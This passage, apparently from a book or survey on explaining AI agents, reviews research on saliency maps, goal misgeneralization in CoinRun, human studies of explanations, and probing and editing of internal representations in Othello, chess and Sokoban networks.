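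*Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) therefore tested maps from five methods, including LIME, the blur method and SARFA, against the agents themselves, using DQN agents for four Atari games. In one test, Huber and colleagues replaced the networks' learned parameters with random numbers, as Adebayo and colleagues had done for image classifiers. The blur method's maps changed little when only the output layer was random, although this layer has the greatest influence on which action the agent chooses. This happened because the method's formula sums over all actions, and the problem largely disappeared when Huber and colleagues counted only the chosen action. The formula cannot explain all the failures in Amidar, because the object-based maps did not use it.

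In another test, the researchers hid the whole frame and uncovered it a few pixels at a time, starting with those the saliency map ranked highest. If a map is faithful, the agent's original output should return quickly. The results depended heavily on how they hid the frame. For Pac-Man, maps made by covering patches in black scored 3.08 when the hidden pixels were black, against 0.53 for a random map. When they used random noise instead, the same maps scored 0.54 and the random map 0.85. No method did well on every version of the test, even after the researchers had tried 4,918 combinations of settings.

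Huber and colleagues also found that the best method depended on which output they wanted to explain. A Q-value combines an estimate of how good the situation is with an estimate of how much better one action is than the others. SARFA best explained the choice of action, and simple covering often best explained the value of the situation. None of the SARFA maps they inspected marked the displayed score, though maps from the other methods regularly did. The score is a good indicator of how the game is going, but it may have little to do with whether to move left or right. A user who doesn't know which of the two estimates a map explains could easily misread it.

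Researchers still use saliency maps as evidence of what agents have learned. *Salience-Invariant Consistent Policy Learning for Generalization in Visual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that its agents' maps mark task-relevant regions more accurately than rival agents' maps do, even when the frame has changed. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a study in which agents' maps became more like human players' gaze as the agents learned. Such comparisons show whether an agent responds to the parts of the screen that people consider important, but not how it uses them. *Attention Trajectories as a Diagnostic Axis for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses saliency maps more systematically, measuring how they change during training. *A Differentiable Atari VCS* still describes a gap between producing explanations of agents and validating them.

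Another recent approach attributes an action to an earlier step instead of to pixels. *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) presents a benchmark in which a method receives an agent's trajectory and one of its actions, and must identify the earliest step that committed the agent to that action and the steps that connect the two. This approach addresses decisions that unfold over time, which a map of a single frame cannot do.

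### Internal features in CoinRun

CoinRun is a platform game in which a figure runs and jumps past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. A program generates a new level each time, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one. Researchers still use the game. *Interpretable Learning Dynamics in Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, uses saliency maps and other methods to compare five agents on it.

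In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) applied attribution to features inside the network. They compressed the activity of its units into a small number of features, identified the objects these features responded to, and calculated how much each feature contributed to the policy and the value function. Their method therefore scores what the network has detected, whereas a saliency map scores the pixels it received.

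This let them trace some of the agent's failures step by step. In one case, an obstacle was temporarily hidden. In others, the network "hallucinated", meaning an internal feature was active although the object it normally responds to was not on the screen. These episodes explained errors in the value function but were too short to affect the agent's behaviour.

A map of the input cannot show that such a detection is a mistake. It can mark the pixels that triggered the detection, but those pixels do not contain the supposed object. Internal features can show what the network wrongly registers as present. But under the working definition, the agent did not take the hallucinated objects to be there, because its behaviour did not change.

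Hilton and colleagues then tested their interpretation by editing the network's weights by hand to blind the agent to particular hazards. The edited agents did fail at those hazards. This is much stronger evidence than a plausible map, because the interpretation predicted these failures and could have been wrong. It supports the claim that the network represents certain hazards and uses those representations to avoid them. The test does not show whether the agent is trying to get the coin, because the standard game always puts the coin at the right-hand end of the level.

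### Running past the coin

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on game levels where the only source of reward was a coin next to a wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels with the coin in a random place. The agents still avoided enemies and obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports the same result from an independent replication.

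Counting coins would have shown this less clearly, because an agent on its way to the end of a level often touches the coin by accident. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a normally trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a simple comparison agent. The trained agent may have done slightly better only because it was better at staying alive.

Langosco and colleagues also compared the critic's value estimates for 950 images from different stages of the levels, with and without a visible coin. The estimates were much higher at the end of a level than elsewhere, and the coin made no discernible difference at any stage. A gradient-based saliency map of the critic highlighted both the coin and the end wall, and the wall at least as much as the coin. Someone who saw only the map could reasonably have concluded that the agent valued reaching the coin next to the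 wall.

An agent's response to the coin can be real and strong without the agent pursuing the coin. Suppose two agents both change their behaviour when we blur the coin. One heads for the coin wherever it is. The other has learned to run right, and uses the coin as a sign that it has reached the last platform and need not jump again. On training levels, the two can make the same moves and have the same saliency maps. Saliency measures how much the output changes when the coin's pixels change, but an agent is pursuing the coin only if it would change course to reach it when the coin is somewhere else.

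Moving the coin rules out one goal, but several others remain. The agents might have been running to the wall or just running right, which produce the same behavior as long as the wall is solid. Langosco and colleagues therefore made a wall that the agent could pass through. All 114 times an agent reached this wall, it kept going right and passed through. The critic's estimate was highest just before the wall, where the coin had always been in training. The critic and the policy had apparently learned different goals, so even a faithful map of the critic would have been a poor guide to where the policy would take the agent.

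They also propose a formal test of pursuit, which compares two explanations of a trajectory. One is that the agent is trying to maximise some reward, not necessarily the one used in training. The other is that it is following a fixed rule with no goal. If the first explanation makes the trajectory more probable, the test classifies the agent as goal-directed. In a small grid world, a policy that went to the goal's old position had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, although it had the wrong goal. The probability was 0.0674 for a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and someone must first decide which goals to consider and how likely each one is.

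Changing the training is easier. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in 2% of the training levels, the agents were much more likely to go for the coin on the test levels. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, agents learned to find the coin anywhere in a level after training with it placed anywhere in the last fifth of each level. These results suggest that the original agents ignored the coin because their training had never required them to distinguish it from the end of the level.

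In another game, agents had to collect keys to open chests, and only the chests gave a reward. Langosco and colleagues trained the agents in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then tested them in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally an agent spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only displayed the keys it already had.

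## Experiments on what people learn from feature scores

Researchers who studied saliency maps of Atari agents often drew conclusions that the maps could not support. Experiments with volunteers show what other people conclude from such explanations, and whether they form a better mental model of how the system works. A good mental model of an agent covers what the agent responds to, what it is pursuing and what it expects to happen, but feature scores directly address only the first of these.

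### Describing a system and predicting it

Researchers usually measure mental models in one of two ways. They ask people to describe how the system works and mark the answers against a list of correct points, or they show people a new situation and ask what the system will do.

People's descriptions of a system show what they believe about it, including beliefs the researchers had not thought to ask about. But somebody has to decide which descriptions are right, which is hard when the system is a neural network, and people may understand more than they write down. Predictions are easier to mark because they can be checked against what the system does, but people can be right for the wrong reason. Anyone watching the two robots at the office door could predict that both would wait, without knowing that one of them took the door to be locked.

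Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, use two kinds of prediction test. In forward simulation, a person predicts the output for a new input. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and its output, then predicts the output for an altered version of that input. If every applicant in a forward test has both an income and a house, a person can pass it under any of the bank's three rules without knowing how the rule combines the two features. The person does need to know this for a counterfactual test in which one of these applicants loses her job.

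Tests in which people predict a model's output can easily overstate how much an explanation helps them. LIME's display includes an estimate of the model's output, so a person who sees it during the test can read off the answer. And if the model is usually right, people can score well by solving the task themselves. In their forward test, Hase and Bansal therefore explained the model's outputs on one set of inputs and tested people on another, and chose the inputs so that the model was wrong as often as it was right.

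### Reward bars

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, used both measures on the same people. They recruited 124 participants at Oregon State University, leaving out computer science majors and anyone who had taken a course in AI. Most participants (78%) had spent at least ten hours playing strategy games.

The researchers wrote their own small game because commercial strategy games offer so many actions that two spectators may not notice the same ones. The agent controls a tank in the middle of a map divided into four quadrants. Forts, towns, cities and other tanks surround it, some hostile and some allied. At each decision point, the agent must attack one of these objects. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses points when it or its allies take damage. A large enemy fort can bring more points than a small one,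 but it also does more damage to the tank. After destroying something, the agent moves to a new map with its remaining health, and the round ends when it dies. The participants followed it through four rounds, with 14 decision points in all.

The agent estimates a Q-value for each possible attack and chooses the highest. A single Q-value shows how many points the agent expects but not where they will come from. Reward bars, which Anderson and colleagues took from earlier work by Erwig and colleagues, split the estimate by type of reward:

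Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Q₆(s, a)

Each term on the right is the agent's estimate of how many future points of one type it will get if it takes action a in situation s. The six types covered damage and destruction separately for enemy forts, allied forts, and towns or cities. A separate network computed each term, and the screen showed the terms as a set of bars for each possible attack.

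Suppose the bars for a large fort show +90 for damage to enemy forts and −40 for damage to allied forts, while those for a small fort show +50 and −20. The agent attacks the large fort because its total is higher, at 50 compared with 30. A viewer can see that the agent chose the large fort even though it predicted more damage to allied forts.

Unlike feature scores, reward bars show what the agent expects to gain or lose. They are also faithful to the agent's choice, because it chooses by adding up the same numbers.

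The participants' saliency maps, by contrast, were about the inputs. Each map showed how much an estimate changed when the researchers altered one property of an object, such as its health, its size or whether it was an ally. The tutorial described the maps as "like where the eyeballs of the AI fall", a comparison that makes it easy to read intentions into the maps.

All four groups of participants saw the game and the score. The first saw nothing else, the second also saw saliency maps, the third also saw reward bars, and the fourth saw both. At each decision point, participants predicted which object the agent would attack and gave a reason. They then saw what the agent did, along with any explanation their group received, so an explanation could help only with later predictions. At the end, they described the agent's method in their own words.

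### What people wrote about the agent

Anderson and colleagues gave a quarter of the marks for each of four ideas: the agent acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies rather than allies, and prefers large, healthy targets. They added small bonuses for finer points and subtracted a little for errors.

People who saw both explanations got significantly higher marks than people who saw neither (p = .005). If the explanations had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur about 0.5% of the time, and the conventional threshold for significance is 5%. The published statistics imply a large gap of about 23 percentage points between the two averages, although marks within each group also varied widely.

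To separate the effects of the two explanations, the researchers compared everyone who had seen reward bars with everyone who had not, and found that the bars helped (p = .0123). The same comparison for saliency maps marginally favoured the maps (p = .0858). Neither explanation alone was significantly better than no explanation. The group with both could also consult up to four times as many saliency maps as the group with only saliency maps, so its advantage may not come only from the combination.

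Two of the agent's designers helped to write the four ideas, which describe what they wanted the agent to do. The marks therefore measure agreement with the designers, who could have been wrong about what the networks had learned. The reward bars may also have revealed one of the ideas. Of the 46 people who wrote that the agent was trying to maximise its score, 36 had seen the bars, which the tutorial described as predictions of future score.

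More interesting are the points that went beyond the basic marks. The agent's estimates contained an error that Anderson and colleagues called "paranoia". The bars for harm to allies were strongly negative even for many attacks on enemies, although the trained agent never seemed to attack an ally if it had another choice. The error came from the learning rule. After each action in training, the agent updated each of its six estimates as follows:

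Q꜀(s, a) ← (1 − α) × Q꜀(s, a) + α × [R꜀(s, a) + γ × Q꜀(s′, a′)]

Here R꜀ is the reward of type c that the agent has just received, s′ is the next situation, a′ is the action it takes there, and α sets how fast it learns. During training the agent sometimes chose a′ at random to explore, and so sometimes attacked its own allies. Its estimates included the losses from these attacks, and still included them after training, when the random attacks had stopped.

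Eight people described this unfounded expectation, and all eight had seen reward bars. Anderson and colleagues gave no significance test, but about half the participants saw the bars, so the chance of all eight coming from those groups would be roughly 1 in 256 if the bars made no difference. The researchers picked the topic out of 18 after reading the answers, which makes striking splits easier to find. The bars are still a plausible cause, because nothing else in the display showed the expectation. A saliency map could show that an ally's presence affected an estimate, but not that the agent was forecasting losses that would never come. The bars didn't label the forecast as mistaken, so people had to notice that it didn't fit what the agent did, and only about one in eight of those who saw the bars mentioned it.

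Saliency maps seemed to help people notice a different point, that the agent changed its behaviour when it was close to death, for example by making what amounted to suicide attacks. Ten of the fifteen people who noticed this had seen saliency maps. This is much weaker evidence, since a split at least that favourable to the maps would occur by chance about 15% of the time.

### Guessing the next target

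The prediction results had no overall winner, and nobody's predictions improved over the 14 decisions. In a longer account of the same experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues argue that the average hides effects that vary by situation.

At four of the decision points, at least three quarters of the participants without any explanation predicted correctly, so an explanation could add little. At three others, participants with both explanations did worst and those with none did best. In one of these cases, the agent attacked the enemy with the least health. One participant with no explanation predicted this target because it had the least health. Another, who had both explanations, tried to account for the tank's own health, the status of each object and the agent's supposed preference for healthy enemies,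 and chose the wrong target.

Anderson and colleagues attribute such failures to too much information. If the four groups had been equally good, they would still have finished in that order by luck at about one decision in 14, so seeing that order at three is suggestive but not conclusive. Two other results also suggest overload. People who saw reward bars reported significantly more mental effort than people who saw only saliency maps, and the group with both explanations ran out of time 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups together. The group with both might have done better with more than eight minutes per decision.

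At two decision points the agent attacked an enemy that was neither the strongest nor the weakest of its kind, and no group did better than guessing among four targets. At one of these points, everyone who had seen only reward bars answered wrong, but some people who had seen both explanations answered correctly by reasoning that the agent was protecting its own health.

Reward bars seemed most useful for the three decisions in which enemy tanks were on the map. The agent ignored tanks unless there was no other enemy to attack, but many people expected it to defend an allied city from a tank, as a human player might. The two groups with reward bars did better than the other two on all three decisions, and some of their members explained that forts brought more points than tanks. None of the six bars concerned damage to enemy tanks, which was a strong clue that the agent left such damage out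 of its calculations.

The people who described the agent best were therefore not reliably the best at predicting what it would do. A person can know that the agent maximises its future score without knowing whether a large fort or a small one will bring more points on a particular map.

### Maps laid over video

Greydanus and colleagues gave people an easier task in their study of Atari agents. They showed 31 students videos of two Breakout agents, one of which relied on hint pixels at the top of the screen. The students watched the videos without saliency maps and then with them, and each time said which agent had the more robust strategy.

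| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| The agent that relied on hints | 15 | 8 |
| The agent that did not | 11 | 18 |
| Can't tell | 5 | 5 |

Before seeing the maps, 21 students thought the first agent relied mainly on the ball. Afterwards, 21 said it relied mainly on the hint pixels. The maps evidently drew attention to the hints, although no comparison group watched the videos twice without maps. The task also suited saliency maps unusually well, because the fault was reliance on a spot on the screen that had nothing to do with the game. Students did not have to work out how either agent used the ball. Even so, 13 of the 31 students failed to pick the better agent.

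Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether saliency maps help people understand agents with different goals in *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*. They trained three agents to play a version of Pac-Man in which large "power pills" let the player eat the ghosts for a while. One agent learned from the ordinary score, one got a reward only for eating power pills, and one got an extra penalty when a ghost caught it.

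The 133 participants, recruited online, watched short clips of each agent. Half saw clips chosen at random from its play. The other half saw a strategy summary, a set of clips chosen to show the agent at important moments. The program measured importance by

I(s) = highest Q-value in s − second-highest Q-value in s

and skipped moments that resembled ones it had already picked. A large gap means the agent expects to lose a lot by not taking its preferred action. Half of the people in each group also saw saliency maps on top of the clips.

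Participants selected the objects they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy, and the researchers scored their choices. Without maps, people who saw summaries averaged 2.5 points and people who saw random clips averaged 1.5 (p = .008). Adding maps to the summaries hardly changed the score. People who saw random clips with maps averaged 0.73, lower than the 1.5 without maps. Huber and colleagues report p = .965 for this comparison, but they tested only for an improvement, so a harmful effect could not have counted as significant.

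In another task, participants chose which of two agents they wanted to play on their behalf. They were right 54% of the time with random clips alone and 65% when maps were added, a difference just short of significance. With summaries, they were right about 70% of the time, whether or not maps were included.

In their written descriptions, people who saw maps more often said that the agents responded mainly to the area around Pac-Man, while people who saw summaries more often identified each agent's goal. Among people who saw summaries, the average mark for descriptions was 2.13 with maps and 1.50 without, but this difference also fell short of significance (p = .088). Huber and colleagues suggest that the agents did not respond directly to the objects they were pursuing, which would explain why highlighting the relevant pixels did not reveal the goals. If so, the maps could have been accurate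 but of little use for identifying goals.

In pilot studies, some participants also misread the maps. They took highlighting spread across the screen as a sign of a good agent that considered a lot of information, when the agent had not yet learned which information was important. Most participants in the main study did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. Those with training in AI chose between agents more accurately with maps than without, but there were only four or five of them in each group.

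### Predicting a classifier

A classifier does not pursue a goal or plan ahead, so feature scores might give people a better grasp of it. Hase and Bansal tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken at least one course in computer science or statistics. One neural network classified film reviews as positive or not, and another predicted from census records whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. The students first predicted the networks' outputs after seeing examples without explanations, then predicted the same outputs again after seeing explanations.

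With LIME, accuracy rose by 11 percentage points on the census records (95% confidence interval about 2 to 20) and by 1 point on film reviews (about −9 to 11). LIME may work better on census records because every record has the same fields, so what a person learns about education from one case applies to the next, whereas film reviews use different words. But the census result could also be due to chance, because Hase and Bansal tested five methods on two kinds of data. If none of the methods worked, ten independent comparisons would still produce a result as strong as LIME's about 13% of the time. Some of the gain may also have come from practice, since the students returned to material they had already seen.

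One review in the counterfactual test shows how feature scores can fail to help people predict a model's output. The review began "A bittersweet film, simple in form" and praised the film's "human events", and the model labeled it positive. In the altered version, the film was "teary" and its events were "devoid", and the model labeled it negative. LIME had given the changed words very small weights in the original, so anyone relying on those weights would have expected the label to stay the same. After seeing explanations, the students gave only 7 correct answers out of 13.

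Hase and Bansal also asked students to rate from 1 to 7 how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. They found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. For film reviews, they estimated that an increase in rating from 4 to 5 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and 5.2 percentage points. A small positive relation remains possible, but developers cannot assume that an explanation has taught users anything just because users say it seems clear.

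Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a much larger experiment, with 1,150 people recruited online. Each participant studied 15 images with the classifier's answers, in three batches of five, and after each batch predicted its answers for seven new images. Some saw heatmaps while studying, but nobody saw them during the tests. The researchers measured the usefulness of an explanation as

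utility = accuracy after training with explanations / accuracy after training without them

so a value of 1 means no benefit. They compared six methods, and showed another group heatmaps that marked eye-catching parts of the picture without using the classifier at all. This last group controlled for the possibility that any heatmap makes people look more carefully.

On a version of the husky and wolf task, people without explanations predicted 62.9% of the answers in the final test. People who had studied heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a method that draws coarse maps from a network's later layers, predicted 84.1%, while those given the uninformative heatmaps predicted 61.4%. The original husky experiment had no such comparison groups, so this result is better evidence that heatmaps help people recognise this kind of shortcut.

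In the second task, the classifier distinguished the leaves of two plant families that non-experts could not tell apart by shape. Three methods gave significant but modest benefits, with utilities between 1.11 and 1.13. The plain gradient was among the least useful methods for the huskies but among the most useful for the leaves, so a method's usefulness on one task does not reliably predict its usefulness on another. In the third task, a network had to tell kit foxes from red foxes and often confused them. None of the six methods helped people predict its answers.

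Colin and colleagues explain the failure by distinguishing where a feature is from what it is. A heatmap can show that the network used a fox's ear, but not whether it responded to the ear's length, shape or colour. If both species have prominent ears, knowing where to look helps very little. The researchers measured how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked, and found that heatmaps were less useful when the regions were more alike. The explanation is convincing, but the statistical support is thin because the pattern depends heavily on differences between only three tasks.

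### Helpful explanations and faithful ones

A successful prediction test shows that an explanation helped people predict a model's output, but not that the explanation is faithful, meaning that it matches what produced the output. *ALMANACS* (2023), a benchmark for explanations of language models, points out that when a model often answers correctly, an "explanation" can improve predictions without containing any information about the model's internals. For example, a note giving the correct answer to each question would help people predict such a model without telling them how it reached its answers. *ALMANACS* therefore tests predictions on questions that differ systematically from the explained examples, where an accurate account of the model should be more useful than a good guess about familiar cases.

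Faithful explanations can also be useless to people. As an extreme example, Colin and colleagues describe giving someone all of a network's parameters, which contain everything needed to compute its answers but which nobody could understand. In their experiments, the methods that did best on a standard measure of faithfulness were not the most useful, and some were among the least useful. The measure tracks how fast the classifier's score falls as researchers delete the pixels that the method scored highest. The results of such tests depend on how the pixels are hidden, as the Atari benchmark showed, so the choice of measure may partly explain the mismatch between faithfulness and usefulness.

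Human experiments are slow and expensive, so researchers have begun to use language models as substitute participants. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) warns that these models can bypass the explanation, so they may predict correctly without learning anything from it. It also reports that Limpijankit and colleagues extended counterfactual tests to systems that generate text in 2025, and found that explanations helped more on tasks that depend on skill than on those that depend on knowledge. Neither result shows how much a person would learn from a saliency map.

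Most of these studies gave students or online workers between a few minutes and two hours to learn about an unfamiliar system. The results for people with AI training are weak evidence that an engineer who works with the same robot every day could learn to use maps that confused the Pac-Man participants. She might also grow used to a misleading map and trust it too much. The samples were too small to rule out modest benefits, especially once the researchers divided people into four or more groups.

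The games did not require participants to work out what the agent assumed about hidden facts, such as whether a door was locked. In the tank game, the agent's input covered every object on the current map, and participants could see the same map. The closest anyone came was noticing the agent's mistaken prediction of harm to allies, and those participants had seen the agent's predictions as well as its inputs.

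## Studies that look for knowledge of the environment inside a network

The reward bars in the tank game could show what the agent expected because its designers had given it a separate output for each type of reward. Most networks have no such outputs, so any estimate they carry of where things are or what will happen next is in the activity of unlabelled units. Researchers look for such estimates with probes and test them with internal edits.

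### How to train a probe

Suppose the engineer with the delivery robot wants to know whether its network carries information about locks. She collects several thousand arrivals at closed doors. For each arrival she records the network's internal activity as a list of numbers, h, and checks whether the door was really locked. She then fits a small model such as

P(locked) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w · h + b)))

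where w · h multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and adds up the results. Fitting means choosing the weights w and the constant b that give the correct answers the highest probability. This is a linear probe, because it only weighs and adds before converting the total into a probability. Finally, she tests it on arrivals that she left out of the fitting.

If the probe does well on those, the robot's internal state varies systematically with the lock, which is the first half of the working definition of knowledge. The probe can also reveal mistakes. If it outputs "locked" at a door that is only stuck, the robot's state there resembles its state at locked doors.

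But the robot may never use the information, just as its program never read the caretaker's timetable. If the network's activity preserves the time and the robot's location, a large enough probe could also learn the timetable from the engineer's labels and predict which doors are locked, even if the network had never computed this. Researchers therefore prefer simple probes and train the same kind of probe on an untrained network for comparison.

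To test for use, the engineer edits the internal state. The weights of a linear probe define a direction, and adding a multiple of it to the activity,

h′ = h + αw

raises the probe's estimate that the door is locked. She leaves the sensor readings alone and lets the rest of the network run from h′. If the robot would otherwise have followed someone through the door and now waits for its operator, its behaviour depends on what she edited. The change must be the one her interpretation predicts, because almost any large disturbance changes behaviour somehow. Edits of the same size in random directions are a useful comparison. If nothing changes, the network may not use the information, or it may hold a second copy that she missed.

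### A network that learned Othello from lists of moves

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, applied both steps to the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs change colour, so a square can switch between black and white many times in a game.

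Li and colleagues trained a network called Othello-GPT, which has the same basic design as the language models behind chatbots but is far smaller. It was trained to predict a legal next move from a list of the squares on which players had placed discs. It never received the rules or a picture of the board. After training on 20 million random legal games, its first choice was illegal 0.01% of the time in new games, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, Li and colleagues trained another copy without any game that opened with a disc on C5, which removed a quarter of all possible games. This copy's error rate on games it had not seen was 0.02%.

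A feature-based explanation of Othello-GPT would score each move in the list. It might show that a prediction depended on the disc placed on D6 ten moves earlier, but not whether the network represented that disc as now black or white. An analyst could work out the colour by replaying the game, but the answer would then come from her own knowledge of the rules.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read the state of every square (empty, black or white) from the network's activity. They tried linear probes and slightly larger nonlinear ones with an extra layer of units. They also tested a version of the network they had trained on records of expert games. The table gives the error rate of each kind of probe at the layer where it did best.

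| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7% | 25.4% |
| Trained on expert games | 23.6% | 9.4% |
| Trained on random legal games | 20.4% | 1.7% |

Always guessing "empty" is wrong about 47% of the time. A probe does better than this even on an untrained network, because the network preserves enough of the move list to help. The nonlinear probe's extra layer hardly helped on the untrained network, which suggests that the probe was not working out the board itself. Its low error on the trained networks came from something they had learned.

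To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues picked one square and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the nonlinear probe's output for that square changed to a different state. They had to repeat the edit at several layers, because later layers partly restored the original board. If the edited board allowed N legal moves, they took the network's N most probable moves and counted how many were illegal and how many legal ones were missing.

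Over 1,000 positions, the network made an average of 0.12 errors on the edited boards, compared with 2.68 if its predictions had stayed the same as before the edit. In another 1,000 cases, the edits produced boards that no sequence of legal moves could reach, and the average was 0.06 errors compared with 2.59. The probe helped to choose the edits but was not used to score the moves, so using it did not guarantee these low error rates. The results for impossible boards are especially strong evidence, because the network could not have learned how to respond to them from its training games.

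### Mine and yours

The linear probes had done so badly that Li and colleagues thought the network's representation of the board was essentially nonlinear. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, showed that linear probes work well when trained on different labels. They trained theirs to distinguish the discs of the player about to move ("mine") from the opponent's ("yours"), rather than black from white. At the best layer these probes were 99.6% accurate, while linear probes for black and white never exceeded 75.0%.

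A pattern of activity that means "mine" stands for black on one turn and white on the next. A linear probe for black applies the same weights on both turns, so it cannot use the pattern. The nonlinear probes had succeeded because they could combine the pattern with information about whose turn it was.

The new description also made editing easier. Nanda and colleagues changed the owner of a disc by adding a single vector at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 2.72 for the unedited network. They could also erase a disc, which left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73.

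The network's representation of the board does not explain everything it does. From about the middle of the game, the network sometimes computed the legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board, and this happened more often towards the end. Nanda and colleagues suggest that it has several ways of finding legal moves, including some shortcuts for nearly full boards, where most empty squares are legal. Edits to the represented board still worked in the second half of the game, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988, so the network was still using it.

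*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) extends the Othello-GPT result to other model designs. It repeated the task with seven language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reports that all seven learned the layout of the board and that the features they learned for it were very similar.

### Saliency maps of the represented board

Once researchers can edit a square in the network's internal state, they can also score it. Li and colleagues defined the score of square s for a predicted move as

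Sₛ = p₀ − pₛ

where p₀ is the probability the network gives to the move and pₛ is the probability after they edit its representation of the square. Colouring the board by these scores produces what they call a latent saliency map.

A latent score is calculated in the same way as an ordinary perturbation score, but it concerns the network's representation of a square's current contents rather than a past move in the input. It can therefore show that the network predicts a move on A4 because it represents B4 as white. Attribution shows more about a system's knowledge when researchers apply it to internal variables, as Hilton and colleagues did for CoinRun. This only works once researchers have used a probe and an edit to establish what those variables stand for.

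The maps for the network trained on random games highlighted almost exactly the discs that made the move legal. Those for the network trained on expert games also highlighted many other squares, presumably because a move's quality depends on more of the board than its legality does. Li and colleagues suggest that an experienced player could guess from the maps alone that the first network was picking out legal moves.

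Latent maps still don't show how the factors combine. A move is legal if there is an unbroken line of the opponent's discs *and* one of the player's own discs at the far end. Changing either part makes the move illegal, so the map shows both. But when a move traps lines in two directions, either line is enough to make it legal. Changing a disc in one line therefore leaves the move legal, and neither line scores high, just as removing one feature at a time gives zero for the bank's "or" rule. Li and colleagues saw this in their maps and left the problem for later research.

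### Looking ahead in chess

To find out whether a network forms expectations, researchers have to look inside it for facts about the future, not just the current board position.

Jenner and colleagues (2024) studied the policy network of Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. A policy network goes directly from a position to probabilities for the next move. It might do this by recognising familiar patterns or by working out internally how play will continue. Jenner and colleagues selected tactical puzzles that the network solved, that had only one best line of play, and that were hard to judge without considering later moves.

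Jenner and colleagues used activation patching, in which a researcher copies part of a network's activity from one run into another. If copying the activity for one square from a run on a different position makes the correct move much less likely, the network was using information it had stored at that square. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025), which repeats the tests, reports unusually large effects from patching the squares where later moves of the solution would land. Jenner and colleagues also disabled individual attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information between squares. They conclude that some form of look-ahead plays an important role in the network's choice in many complicated positions.

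Feature scores could not have established this, because the reader still has to work out the line of play, as with the SARFA map of the trapped rook and queen. A square that matters only because a piece will land there in three moves may also be empty in the current position, so a method that works by removing pieces cannot test it.

Because the puzzles were chosen to require look-ahead, the study does not show how often the network looks ahead in ordinary positions. Jenner and colleagues also did not establish how the look-ahead works or whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found evidence that the network considers several lines. He also found that it can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead, although this varies greatly between positions.

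Look-ahead does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* examines puzzles it calls forgotten to find out whether look-ahead fails in them or works normally but something else overrides it. It concludes that learned priors, which are general preferences the network acquired in training, can do this. Such a network would contain a correct forecast but not act on it. On the working definition, the network would not count as expecting the forecast to come true in that position, because its behaviour does not depend on the forecast.

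### Plans in Sokoban

In the game Sokoban, the player has to push boxes onto marked squares. The player cannot pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies DRC, an agent that learned the game by trial and error. DRC is model-free, meaning its designers gave it no component for simulating the game.

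Bush and colleagues first trained probes to detect facts that a planner would need, such as the direction in which a box will eventually leave a given square. This direction depends on the agent's future actions, so the current picture does not show it. The researchers then used the probes to track how a plan formed during the agent's computation. The process resembled a bidirectional search, which works forwards from the start and backwards from the goal until the two paths meet. Finally, they edited the representations of plans and confirmed that the agent's behaviour changed.

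The agent can do better when it gets extra time to compute before it acts. Bush and colleagues found that it began to benefit from this time at the same point in training as its internal plans appeared, as one would expect if it uses the time to plan.

A saliency map of the same agent might mark a box, its target and the wall between them. The map could look the same whether the agent has a complete route for the box or always pushes the nearest box towards the nearest target. Moving the box, as in the coin experiments, could distinguish these two agents, but only in levels where they choose different pushes. An internal plan that researchers can read and alter gives direct evidence of what the agent plans to do several steps later.

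### A taxi with a bad map, or a lost taxi

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) argue in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* that a network can produce nearly perfect outputs without representing its world correctly. They trained networks to predict the next turn in taxi rides through Manhattan, each written as a starting point, a destination and a list of turns. Some networks learned from the shortest routes, some from noisy versions of those routes and some from random walks. The best network, trained on random walks, chose a legal turn 99% of the time.

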